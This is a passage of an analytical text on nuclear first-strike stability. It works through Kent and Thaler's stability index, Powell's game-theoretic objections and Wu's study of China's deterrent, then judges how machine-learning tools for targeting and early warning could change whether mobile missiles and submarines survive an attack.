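Glenn Kent, the retired Air Force general whose distinction between first-strike and crisis stability appeared earlier, took up this problem because he had doubts about deterrence. In his 2008 RAND memoir, he recalls that planners compared the Soviet cost of attacking with the cost of peace, which was zero, so attacking never seemed worthwhile. But in a crisis, leaders might compare attacking with waiting, as in the threshold formula. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) therefore called first-strike stability a more demanding criterion than deterrence. *First-Strike Stability* (Kent and Thaler, RAND, 1989) presented the method as a way to evaluate strategic forces.

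Kent and Thaler define the cost of a nuclear exchange to one side as

C = D(self) + λ × (1 − D(other)),

where each D is the share of a country's "value" that the exchange destroys. The second term counts damage that a side fails to inflict on its enemy. Kent set λ at 0.3, on the reasoning that governments care more about protecting themselves than about hurting the other side. If each country loses 70 percent of its value, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

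The index combines four such costs:

I = (C1 of A / C2 of A) × (C1 of B / C2 of B).

C1 is a side's cost when it strikes first, and C2 is its cost when it is struck first. Each fraction is that side's threshold, with Kent's definition of cost in place of L, so the index is the product of the two thresholds. It equals 1 when neither side gains by striking first and falls to 0 if either side could strike first at no cost to itself.

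To find the four costs, the analyst first needs what Kent called a drawdown curve. It shows how many weapons the victim still has, and how many the attacker has left for other targets, as the attacker works down from the most rewarding targets to the least. The table shows how many weapons B has left as A attacks, and A's threshold after each step.

| A's next step | B's missiles left | Threshold, proportional damage | Threshold, saturating damage |
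|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Submarines in port | 180 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Launchers in garrison | 160 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| One warhead per silo | 80 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Second warhead per silo | 64 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Dispersed launchers | 52 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Submarines at sea | 51 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

Hunting the submarines at sea destroys one missile on average, so A might well save those weapons for something else. Kent expected attackers to skip the least rewarding targets.

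The second input is a damage curve for each country. Kent counted population, war industry, forces for regional wars and the national leadership as value. By this measure, 2,000 weapons would damage about 80 percent of American value but only 55 percent of Soviet value, which was less concentrated. The third input is λ, which the user can change.

If we assume that A could destroy everything B values whoever fired first, we can complete the index for the invented states. B then can't protect itself by striking first, but it still has some reason to, because if it waited it would lose most of its missiles, and with them much of its ability to punish A. With proportional damage, A's fraction is 0.26 and B's is 0.82, and the index is 0.21. With saturating damage, the fractions are 0.87 and 0.96, and the index is 0.84. The choice of damage curve again changes the result from alarming to reassuring.

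Kent and colleagues found the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s fairly stable. Even on an ordinary day, each side had enough survivable weapons that the other couldn't limit damage much by striking first. They were surprised to find, among other things, that the index improved when submarines went to sea and mobile missiles left their garrisons, because many people thought then, as they do now, that putting forces on alert makes war more likely. For example, if B dispersed its remaining launchers and sent its other two submarines to sea, 84 missiles would survive instead of 51, and A's threshold would rise from 0.26 to 0.42 with proportional damage, or from 0.87 to 0.97 with saturating damage. Kent still preferred forces that were survivable every day, because they don't depend on leaders taking the right action during a crisis.

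The index also showed that cutting arsenals does not necessarily help. Suppose a treaty made B scrap all 60 of its mobile missiles. B would have 140 left, of which 23 would survive an attack, and A's threshold would drop to 0.16 or 0.60, depending on the damage curve. For this reason, Kent criticised proposals to ban mobile missiles, or to cut submarines without keeping a larger share at sea. The team also noticed that cheating could be stabilising, since an enemy can't target hidden missiles, but decided not to emphasise that result. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990), a sequel on missile defences, found that competitive deployment generally eroded stability.

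Kent used the index to compare forces and didn't claim to measure absolute stability. That caution is necessary because different situations can produce the same score. The index is 0.25 if both sides have a threshold of 0.5, or if one side has no incentive to strike first and the other has a threshold of 0.25. The remedy would involve both countries' forces in the first case but only one country's in the second. Launch on warning also raises the index. If B fired its silo missiles before A's warheads landed, 147 missiles would reach A and the proportional threshold would climb to 0.74. The index doesn't account for the possibility that B might launch on a false alarm.

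Other analysts use the costs differently. Canavan's 1997 paper lists three measures: the ratio C1/C2, the difference between the two costs, and C2 alone. The ratio and the difference usually give similar results, but C2 alone, which some Russian analyses use, can give very different ones. In the example, A's loss from a B first strike is 200 warheads whether B's missiles are easy or hard to destroy, so a measure based only on that loss would miss any change in how many of B's missiles survive.

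### Powell's objection

The advantage of striking first is only one of several interacting factors that affect whether a crisis is stable. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 1989) uses game theory to describe crises in which each side would do better by striking first than by being struck, yet neither ever strikes. Four general conditions guarantee this outcome, and relaxing them shows where instability could come from. The threshold and the index are therefore too narrow, because both treat the advantage of firing first as the source of danger.

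A crisis can be stable despite such an advantage because only one side can be first. If A and B have the same information and agree that B is 60 percent likely to be first, they must also agree that A's chance is at most 40 percent. So if both thresholds are above one half, at least one side has no reason to fire out of fear. Once the other side realises this, it has no reason to fear an attack either.

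Powell's 1990 book chapter, *Stability and the lack of control*, extends the analysis to more than two powers. With M nuclear superpowers, a crisis is completely stable if the threshold for a first strike is greater than (M − 1)/M, which is two-thirds for three powers and about 0.89 for nine. If every power had the same threshold as A under saturating damage, 0.87, the condition would hold for up to seven powers. With a threshold of 0.26, it would not hold for any number of powers. The condition is only sufficient, so a crisis that fails it may still end peacefully. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (Best and Bracken, 1995) also extends the force-counting approach to more than two powers, by measuring the incentives of every possible coalition of nuclear states.

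Powell's stability proof is no reassurance when governments hold inconsistent beliefs. In a real crisis, A might be 70 percent sure that B will strike first while B is 70 percent sure that A will. Those estimates can't both be right, but each government acts on its own estimate.

The threshold formula also leaves out the option of giving way. In Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), a state in a crisis repeatedly chooses between holding on at greater risk and backing down. Its resolve is the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will accept to prevail. If both sides knew which had more resolve, the less resolute side would never start a confrontation, so crises happen only when the balance of resolve is uncertain.

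Suppose A would lose 2 percent of everything it values by conceding a disputed island, and 26 or 87 percent by striking first. If the concession would end the danger, A should concede rather than fire, whatever p is. This changes how to interpret a low threshold, because for most of a crisis a frightened government has less damaging options than a nuclear attack. The comparison between firing and waiting applies best at the end, when leaders believe that the enemy is about to launch and that there is no time for a concession to work.

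### China's forces in Wu's model

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) applied a simplified exchange model to real forces to test China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that ability "far from assured" in every case. Beijing nevertheless kept a small force for decades, although many strategists hold that a state must be certain it can retaliate. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

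The theory behind this standard is "first strike uncertainty". Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* explains that China deters by making sure an attacker can't be confident of destroying every missile. That uncertainty must still be high enough to affect the attacker's decision. If A attacks a hypothetical force of 20 silo missiles with two warheads per silo, as before, an average of only 0.8 missiles survive. Although that average is low, the chance that none survive is 0.96 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 44 percent, so A would have a 56 percent chance of leaving at least one missile able to retaliate. If A's warheads had a kill probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the chance of destroying every missile would fall to 15 percent. A president who isn't sure which kill probability is right has a good reason not to attack.

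China has accepted this risk partly to keep control. According to the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, a summary of a talk by Wu, Chinese nuclear philosophy puts political control ahead of survivability and relies on the taboo against using nuclear weapons. B makes a similar trade-off by leaving 20 launchers in garrison and two submarines in port. They are easier to guard and supervise there, but B would have 33 more survivors if it sent them out.

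The threshold formula also omits the harm A might suffer for breaking the taboo even without retaliation, such as the loss of allies, fallout or public revulsion. Adding this harm as K makes the threshold (L1 + K)/L2. If K is a tenth of everything A values, the proportional threshold rises from 0.26 to 0.36. If the victim has only a small arsenal, L2 is small, and K could be large enough that even certainty of being attacked would not justify striking first. This may help explain why a state facing China's small force had little reason to pre-empt, even though it might have destroyed most of that force.

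Wu's work is strong evidence that a state can choose to live without assured retaliation, but weaker evidence that uncertainty prevented an attack, because Washington and Moscow may have had no reason to attack China in the years modelled. Wu's most recent case is from 2010, and China has since enlarged its arsenal, so the model's conclusion about that year can't replace a new count.

### Common errors and how to spot them

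An average can hide outcomes that matter. In B's table, the submarines supply an average of 19 surviving missiles, but each submarine at sea carries ten, so a real attack would leave 0, 10 or 20. A single number of survivors with no range is the usual sign that an analyst has relied on the average alone. If every loss in the example is independent, the total will usually fall between 42 and 60. A range that narrow hardly changes the threshold, which may explain why analysts feel safe leaving it out.

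The range is narrow only because the calculation treats kills as independent, which is the second common error. A has a 30 percent chance of finding each dispersed launcher, but it uses the same sensors and software to search for all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 30 percent chance that the search works and A destroys all 40, and a 70 percent chance that it fails and A destroys none. An average of 28 launchers still survive, but the total number of survivors is now about 23 or 63, and almost never 51. Under saturating damage, the threshold falls from 0.87 to 0.82, because the chance of a successful search lowers A's expected loss by more than the chance of a failed one raises it.

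The effect is far larger on the chance that B loses everything. That chance is about 5 in 10^26 if the losses are independent. It is about one in 4,000 if the launchers either all survive or are all lost, and the same is true of the two submarines at sea. A probability as small as the first figure is a sign that somebody has multiplied many small chances together without checking whether one cause could produce all the losses.

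Shared causes of failure can help the defender's silo missiles survive. If the first warhead misses because of a fault in A's guidance, the second may miss for the same reason. In the worst case for A, the second warhead adds nothing, and 20 silo missiles survive instead of four. B's total then rises to 67, and A's threshold rises to 0.34 or 0.93.

A's planners have to worry that 63 of B's missiles might survive, while B's planners have to worry that only 23 will. Uncertainty can therefore deter A but also frighten B into building more missiles or launching them sooner. An assessor who relies on first-strike uncertainty to keep the peace should calculate both ends of the range.

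The third error is to leave out emotion and misperception. An analyst makes it by concluding from a high threshold alone that a crisis would be safe, or by treating p as a fact that both sides know. Kent deliberately excluded stress, wrong information and misread intentions, believing that nobody could quantify them. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) instead models how people decide.

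Leaders act on what they believe about the forces. Suppose A's commanders wrongly think they can destroy every dispersed launcher. They would expect 23 survivors and, under saturating damage, calculate a threshold of 0.60. If they also put the chance of attack at 0.70, they would fire, even though the true threshold is 0.87 and they should wait.

An analyst can report how large a mistake in estimating the chance of attack would change a president's decision to fire, though not calculate how frightened the president will be. If A's leaders put the chance of attack at 25 percent, they would have to raise that estimate by 62 percentage points before firing made sense under saturating damage, but by only one point under proportional damage.

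## Judging machine-assisted targeting of missiles and submarines

Software that finds hidden weapons can affect strategic stability by reducing the number of missiles that would survive a first strike, or by making a government believe that fewer would survive. In the example, 47 of B's 51 expected survivors are on dispersed trucks or on submarines at sea. Those missiles are safe only while A can't locate them, so better search software threatens them most.

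*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known case that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. It estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017, according to the Belfer Center's summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. With warheads that effective, A would leave one of B's silo missiles instead of four. Either number adds little to B's surviving total, so the argument depends on whether technology is undermining concealment.

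Lieber and Press pointed to better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and to faster data processing. They accepted that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge", and used the 1991 Gulf War as a comparison. Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from trucks and drove away, while coalition aircraft searched the desert for them. Aircrews reported destroying dozens of launchers, but an official American survey after the war couldn't confirm any of these claims. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but detecting a launcher isn't enough to destroy it.

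### From a picture to a destroyed launcher

To destroy a missile truck that has left its garrison, A has to detect it, identify it, keep track of it and hit it before it moves out of reach. One failure saves the launcher, so

chance of destroying a launcher = detection × identification × tracking × strike,

where each factor is the chance of success at that step, given success at the steps before it. A's 0.3 chance against each dispersed launcher could come from 0.8 for detection, 0.75 for identification, 0.625 for tracking and 0.8 for the strike. If software then identified every launcher perfectly, the overall chance would rise only to 0.4, and 47 of B's missiles would survive instead of 51. If it made detection perfect as well, the chance would be 0.5 and 43 would survive. To reach 0.9, A would need better than 0.97 at every step.

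**Detection.** Camera satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 percent of the time. They also checked hourly weather in 2021 for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at once for only 64 hours that year. One commercial fleet of 21 satellites photographs a given place about six times a day, so a truck averaging 40 kilometres an hour could be 160 kilometres away by the next pass.

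Radar works at night and through cloud. One mode builds a detailed picture of the ground, and another detects the small frequency shift that a moving vehicle adds to the echo. The second mode is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed produces a far larger shift. It also cannot detect a parked truck, so tracking requires both modes.

Continuous radar coverage used to be too expensive. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2007 that 21 large radar satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for twenty years. Those satellites could have imaged a given area in fine detail only 20 to 40 percent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. But each one searches only about a hundredth as much ground as a large satellite, and a hundred of them would cost nearly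 as much as one more large satellite, at about $1 billion. Small satellites make it cheap to image known places often, but they have done much less to lower the cost of watching a whole country.

Machine learning helps most at the identification step. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the search for a launcher as separating signal from noise, which suits machine learning well. A trained model can go through more images in a day than a large staff of analysts, and compare them with older pictures, radar returns and radio signals. As Horowitz notes, software that combines such sources quickly enough could allow tracking in nearly real time.

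Trucks far outnumber missile launchers, so even a low error rate can produce mostly false targets. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a model which mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 percent of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. Suppose that in a country with far fewer vehicles, a model checks 4 million trucks and buses and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of them, or 400. If it also flags 36 of 40 launchers, only about one flag in twelve is a launcher. A second sensor would remove nearly all the false alarms if its errors were unrelated to the first sensor's, but far fewer if both sensors tended to mistake the same vehicles, such as fuel tankers, for launchers.

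A model's reported confidence can also be wrong. The US Air Force trained an experimental target-recognition program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Recognition software has improved much since that test became public in 2021, so current models' accuracy may be very different. A commander would still want to know how a current model performs in conditions its developers did not foresee.

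**Tracking.** For a first strike, A has to know where all 40 launchers are at the same moment. It loses sight of a launcher whenever the truck enters a tunnel or forest, or when no satellite is overhead, and then has to find it again. If A has a 90 percent chance of finding the launcher after each gap, it has a 59 percent chance of still tracking it after five gaps. Software can improve these odds by learning which roads and hiding places the crews prefer, so predictable crews lose much of the benefit of moving.

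**Strike.** Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, and a warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 kilometres. When the missile arrives, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where A last saw it. A needs about seven warheads to cover a single road in both directions, but about 45 to cover the whole circle. Fetter and Sankaran give similar ranges, from several to a dozen for a launcher confined to one road and at least several dozen for one that can use many roads or leave them. At 45 warheads per launcher, A would need 1,800 for B's 40 dispersed launchers, nine times as many as it fires at the silos.

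Those figures apply only if A fires the instant it sees the launcher. If analysis and orders take another 30 minutes, the radius doubles and A needs about 180 warheads for each launcher. Software that cut this delay to five minutes would reduce the number to about 60, but software cannot shorten the flight itself.

A could avoid the barrage by sending new coordinates to missiles in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, partly because it fears that an enemy could block the signal or divert the warhead. Its ballistic warheads also can't steer after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes into the flight. Armed drones circling near the launchers would solve the timing problem, but they would have to survive in B's airspace.

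### Disguises, decoys and the garrison gate

Launcher crews can make all of this harder by simple means, such as parking under trees or bridges, staying off the radio and moving at irregular times. Dummy launchers also help. If B put out 200 dummies that A could not tell from B's 40 real launchers, and A could strike 60 targets, A would hit ten real launchers on average.

Fetter and Sankaran think making a real launcher look ordinary can be even more effective. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked from the outside like a common articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite pictures, no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. To deceive satellites that detect radio signals, a state could set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to produce convincing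 radio traffic.

Small, deliberate changes to an image, or to a physical object such as a road sign, can cause a machine-learning model to misclassify it. Changes that fool one model often fool others, so B could develop them against its own software without seeing A's. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such changes. But nobody has found a change that fools every model, and B would need one that worked from many angles and in radar as well as ordinary light. Neither side could be sure before a war whether B's changes would work.

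MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, simulated the whole contest between radar satellites and missile trucks. Tracking the trucks well enough to attack them took 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat the system, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously. The cost estimate may be out of date, since satellites and launches keep getting cheaper, but the finding about countermeasures matters more because it does not depend on the system's cost.

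Disguise works less well when launchers are leaving their garrisons. A knows where the garrisons are and can watch them continuously with a few satellites, so software that recognises preparations to leave may be useful long before any software can follow a launcher across a forest. Fetter and Sankaran worry that detecting these preparations could give an attacker a reason to strike before the launchers scatter. In the example, full dispersal would raise B's survivors from 51 to 84. Dispersal may therefore be dangerous while it is under way, because a leader in A who saw the preparations and believed war was certain would have to decide quickly whether to strike first.

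### The hunt for Iran's launchers

Israel and the United States have recently tried to destroy a large force of mobile missiles in wartime. In June 2025, Iran's air defences could not protect launchers as they left underground bases, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). Israeli aircraft struck the launchers and the tunnel entrances, trapping the missiles still inside.

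The larger test began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli forces opened a new campaign against Iran. *Israel claims 300 missile launchers destroyed*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, reports that the missile analyst Hoffmann credits the early successes to prewar intelligence on storage bases and dispersal routes, and to a presumably large number of drones that flew over Iran almost unopposed. The drones supplied the continuous tracking that coalition forces lacked in 1991.

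Progress then slowed. On 12 March Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of the launchers, a share that had hardly changed despite a week of intensive strikes, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). Two sources in a report carried by KQ2, an American television station, said Iranian crews were succeeding by firing and then moving. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, citing American intelligence assessments reported by The New York Times, adds that Iran used decoys and underground sites and quickly restored damaged launchers.

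By early April the two allies disagreed about how many of Iran's missile launchers had survived. American assessments put about 50 percent intact, while Israel considered only 20 to 25 percent operational, according to Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026). The estimates differed mainly because the Americans counted launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed, and the Israelis didn't. The American method is safer for judging a nuclear force, because the crew of a buried launcher may be able to dig it out and retaliate a week later.

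This evidence supports Lieber and Press more than the record of 1991 does. An attacker with good intelligence and control of the air can now destroy many mobile launchers. But the campaign took weeks, during which Iran kept firing, so a nuclear state under that kind of attack would have had time to retaliate. An attacker also could not expect to fly drones freely over a country with strong air defences on the first day of a war. Hoffmann's explanation depends on known bases and drones overhead, so it provides little evidence about whether software could find trucks across a large country from satellite pictures alone.

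SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, argued in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that large and varied arsenals will probably stay fairly secure in the near term, but that smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. An attacker has fewer launchers to track in these countries and may have fewer roads to watch.

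### Why sea water hides submarines

Sea water absorbs radio and radar waves quickly because it conducts electricity. Light travels farther, but even blue-green light, which travels farthest, fades within a few hundred metres at most. Sound can cross an ocean, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. But layers of water at different temperatures bend sound and leave zones it hardly reaches, and waves, ships and animals add noise. A modern missile submarine moving slowly may be quieter than the water around it.

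Searchers have also tried to detect other traces, such as surface waves. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look closely. Fetter and Sankaran report that a submarine at a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 5 knots leaves no detectable surface waves, so missile submarines on patrol have good reason to stay deep and slow.

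A steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive can detect it only ten times farther away. Ordinary magnetic sensors can find a well-demagnetised missile submarine at a few hundred metres. Sensors that use quantum effects might extend this to a few kilometres, or to 10 kilometres at the theoretical limit. At that sensitivity, natural changes in the Earth's field are far stronger than the signal from the hull. Engineers would also have to make a laboratory instrument work at sea for months.

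### The argument over a transparent ocean

People who expect the ocean to become "transparent" think many weak sensors will work together to make it so. A navy could place listening devices on the seabed, send out uncrewed underwater vehicles and drop floating sensors from aircraft, then use software to combine faint signals that mean little separately. Horowitz describes how pattern recognition could help a navy choose where to search and help a ship keep track of a submarine it has detected. Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme, built large sets of ocean data and used machine learning to try to outperform people at tracking.

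History gives this case some support. According to Lieber and Press, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. It did so with far worse computers than any navy has now. A rival could do the same to a state whose submarines are noisy, few and dependent on known exit routes, and software would let the rival do it with fewer trained people.

The sceptics reply that modern submarines are much harder to find. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange of letters, Snyder and Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for doubting that American missile submarines would survive. The Cold War record is not such a basis, because it shows that quiet American submarines could track noisier Soviet ones.

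The size of the ocean also makes submarines hard to find. Fetter and Sankaran note that American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. They assume a reliable magnetic sensor with a range of 5 kilometres, which is better than anything in service. Each sensor would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area continuously would take nearly 4 million of them. Sweeping it once a day would take about 10,000 aerial drones or 100,000 underwater vehicles. Between sweeps, a submarine moving at 5 knots could travel more than 200 kilometres.

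These numbers shrink quickly if the patrol area is small. A submarine with short-range missiles might have to stay within a million square kilometres, which about 350 underwater vehicles could sweep daily. But such waters are often close to the coast of the submarine's owner, whose ships and aircraft could hunt the underwater vehicles.

Narrow passages are easier still to cover. The Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, is about 250 kilometres wide, so 25 of these imagined sensors could form a line across it. With a range of 300 metres, closer to what ordinary magnetic sensors achieve, the line would need more than 400. Horowitz thinks that even for British and Chinese submarines, which have to leave through known passages, so many sensors would be needed that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve, as well as AI.

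A line of sensors also shows only that a submarine has passed, so a vehicle then has to follow it for weeks. A small battery-powered vehicle can't match a nuclear submarine's speed and endurance, and any tracking vehicle has to be quiet enough that the crew doesn't hear it. It also has trouble reporting what it finds, because radio doesn't work at depth, while underwater sound carries little data and may give the vehicle away. If it surfaces to transmit, it may lose the submarine. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that only a nuclear-powered vehicle could keep up, and that a submarine could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys to confuse it.

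Machine learning can pick a faint signal out of noise, but only if the signal reached a sensor. Sceptics of ocean transparency have the better case when it comes to large, quiet fleets in the open ocean. But the case for transparency is strong enough that a country with a few noisy submarines leaving from one port shouldn't assume they are safe.

### Running the example again

Suppose A overcomes these difficulties and can destroy each dispersed launcher with probability 0.9 instead of 0.3. On average, four of those 40 missiles survive, and B's total falls from 51 to 27. If A can also destroy each submarine at sea with probability 0.5 instead of 0.05, the total falls to 18. The table uses the same method and damage curves as before.

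| What A can do | Expected survivors | A's threshold, proportional damage | A's threshold, saturating damage | Kent and Thaler's index, saturating damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 51 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Find submarines better | 42 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Find launchers better | 27 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Find both better | 18 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

With both improvements, firing becomes worthwhile under saturating damage once the chance of attack is a little more than even. Under proportional damage, the earlier estimate of 25 percent is now well above the threshold. Better tracking has therefore weakened first-strike stability under either curve, even though B has lost no missiles in peacetime.

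A still could not count on disarming B. If A has a 0.9 chance of destroying each launcher, independent of the others, its chance of destroying all 40 is 0.9^40, or 1.5 percent. That rises to 13 percent at 0.95 per launcher and 67 percent at 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 spares A fewer than four warheads on average, but it makes destroying all 40 likely, when before the chance was negligible. Even then, B would on average have four missiles left in silos and others on any submarines that escaped.

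As before, misses are unlikely to be independent, because one search covers all the launchers. If the software finds all 40 on nine days in ten and none on the tenth, an average of four still survive, but the chance of destroying all 40 is 90 percent, compared with 1.5 percent if misses were independent. An assessor should ask the developers whether a reported success rate of 90 percent means that the software finds every launcher on nine days in ten or nine launchers in ten on any given day.

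If the submarines at sea also survive or sink together, the two improvements raise the chance that B loses everything from about one in 4,000 to about one in 130. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the silos, because A has less than a 2 percent chance of destroying all 100.

Whether these odds would deter A depends on how much A's leaders fear a small retaliation. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, describes an "optimistic" school that thinks even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack. China's long reliance on first-strike uncertainty fits this view. The pessimists worry more about the weaker side. As Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, describes their argument, a small nuclear state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to "go early and go massively". Both schools can be right about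 the same two states, since 18 surviving missiles may be enough to restrain A but too few to reassure B.

### When a belief in vulnerability is enough

A tracking system can make a crisis more dangerous even if it doesn't work. Suppose A's new system can't find any of B's launchers, and 51 of B's missiles would still survive. B can't inspect the software, so it judges by the satellites, the budget and perhaps a confident speech by one of A's generals, and concludes that only 18 would survive. B now thinks A needs to be only 51 percent sure of an attack before firing, instead of 87 percent. B may scatter its trucks at the first sign of trouble, allow local commanders to fire or move towards launch on warning. A sees these preparations and becomes more worried about an attack.

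A may also trust the system and fire when it should wait, like the commanders in the earlier example who overrated their search for launchers. Horowitz writes that people typically overrate a new technology at first, then underrate it after disappointments. For targeting software, the early period is more dangerous, because A may be overconfident just when B is most afraid.

Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, argues that merely believing a rival leads in AI could push a state towards pre-emption. Sethi quotes a 2018 RAND report's warning that AI may be destabilising because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty". But Sethi thinks the basis for deterrence remains, because no attacker can be certain of disarming its opponent.

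A can't easily correct B's mistake. If A explained why its software fails, B would learn how to defeat it, and B might suspect a trick anyway. B has a similar problem, because proving its launchers are safe could reveal how it hides them. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in such searches, and warned against judging the results by narrow measures of performance.

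An assessor can still look for evidence of whether launchers are really vulnerable or only feared to be. The most useful evidence comes from testing the whole sequence from detection to strike against crews who are trying to hide. The test should measure how long A keeps track of each launcher, how many false targets it pursues and how long a weapon takes to arrive. An assessor can learn very little about these from accuracy on stored pictures. Even a good exercise has limits, because B may save its best disguises for war, and A would have no time to repair its system during a first strike. In 1991 Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris disrupted the American Patriot defence system until engineers had made eleven changes to its software.

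Outsiders can see some of the evidence. For example, they can count radar satellites, and a state with only ten is unlikely to be tracking every launcher in a large country. B can also test how easily its own missile forces can be found by buying commercial images, training a model on them and seeing how often the model finds its launchers. If B can find them, A probably can too, but failure is weaker evidence because A may have better sensors. At sea, if foreign aircraft or submarines repeatedly turn up near B's secret patrol areas, B should take that seriously.

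A state's fear shows in actions such as how often it moves its launchers, what it spends on decoys and what it writes into its doctrine. SIPRI notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar, so Russia has reason to fear for its parked bombers. But its fear is not evidence that anyone can track its missile trucks or submarines.

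An assessment of a targeting system should therefore give two survivor counts, one based on the best technical evidence and one based on what the rival appears to believe. For the system that failed, those counts are 51 and 18. The first is more useful for predicting what would happen in a war, and the second for predicting what B will do in a crisis.

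## Judging machine-assisted early warning

A state that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack depends more on accurate warning. In the worked example, B can expect to lose 96 silo missiles in an attack unless it launches them on warning, but launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

Kent and Thaler's measure of cost can be used to calculate how sure B would need to be that an attack is real before launching. The calculation again assumes that A would destroy everything B values once a war began. With proportional damage, B's cost is 1.080 if it launches and 1.224 if it waits and a real attack arrives. The cost of waiting is higher in that case because fewer of B's missiles get through to punish A. If B waits and no attack comes, its cost is zero. Launching therefore has the lower expected cost only if B puts the chance that the attack is real above 1.080/1.224,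 or 0.88. With saturating damage, the threshold rises to 0.96 because the 51 missiles that would survive if B waited are enough to ruin A.

If A could find both the trucks and the submarines more easily, B would expect only 18 survivors, and its threshold under saturating damage would fall from 0.96 to 0.88. A less certain alarm would then justify firing. An assessor therefore needs to know the expected number of survivors before judging whether a warning system is good enough.

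### What an alarm is worth

Suppose B has one sensor, which detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. How far to trust an alarm also depends on how likely an attack was that day. If the daily chance is 1 in 10,000, a million days would bring 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only 9 percent of the alarms would be real. If the daily chance is 1 in 100, as it might be in a severe crisis, the same million days would bring 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so 91 percent would be real. In general,

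chance that an alarm is real = d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a)),

where d is the share of attacks the sensor detects, f is the daily chance of a false alarm and a is the daily chance of an attack. The table extends the sum to two sensors of the same quality.

| What B's sensors show | Attack chance 1 in 10,000 a day | Attack chance 1 in 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from B's only sensor | 9% | 91% |
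| Alarms from two independent sensors | 99% | 99.99% |
| Two alarms, where a shared fault causes a tenth of each sensor's false alarms | 49% | 99% |
| Two alarms, where a shared fault causes all false alarms | 9% | 91% |
| One alarm, while an independent second sensor is working and silent | 0.1% | 9% |

A second sensor helps so much because unrelated faults would produce two false alarms on the same day only once in a million days. The table understates the benefit, since the two alarms would also have to come within minutes of each other and show the same attack. American officers therefore check satellite warnings against radar. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), calls this cross-check "a fundamental and critical design feature".

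Shared software can undo much of the gain from a second sensor. If both sensors send their data through one program, and a fault in it causes a tenth of each sensor's false alarms, then two alarms in calm times mean only about an even chance that an attack is real. An engineer may want to merge the data early so that one model can learn from both sensors. That might improve detection but leave officers with something closer to one independent sensor than two.

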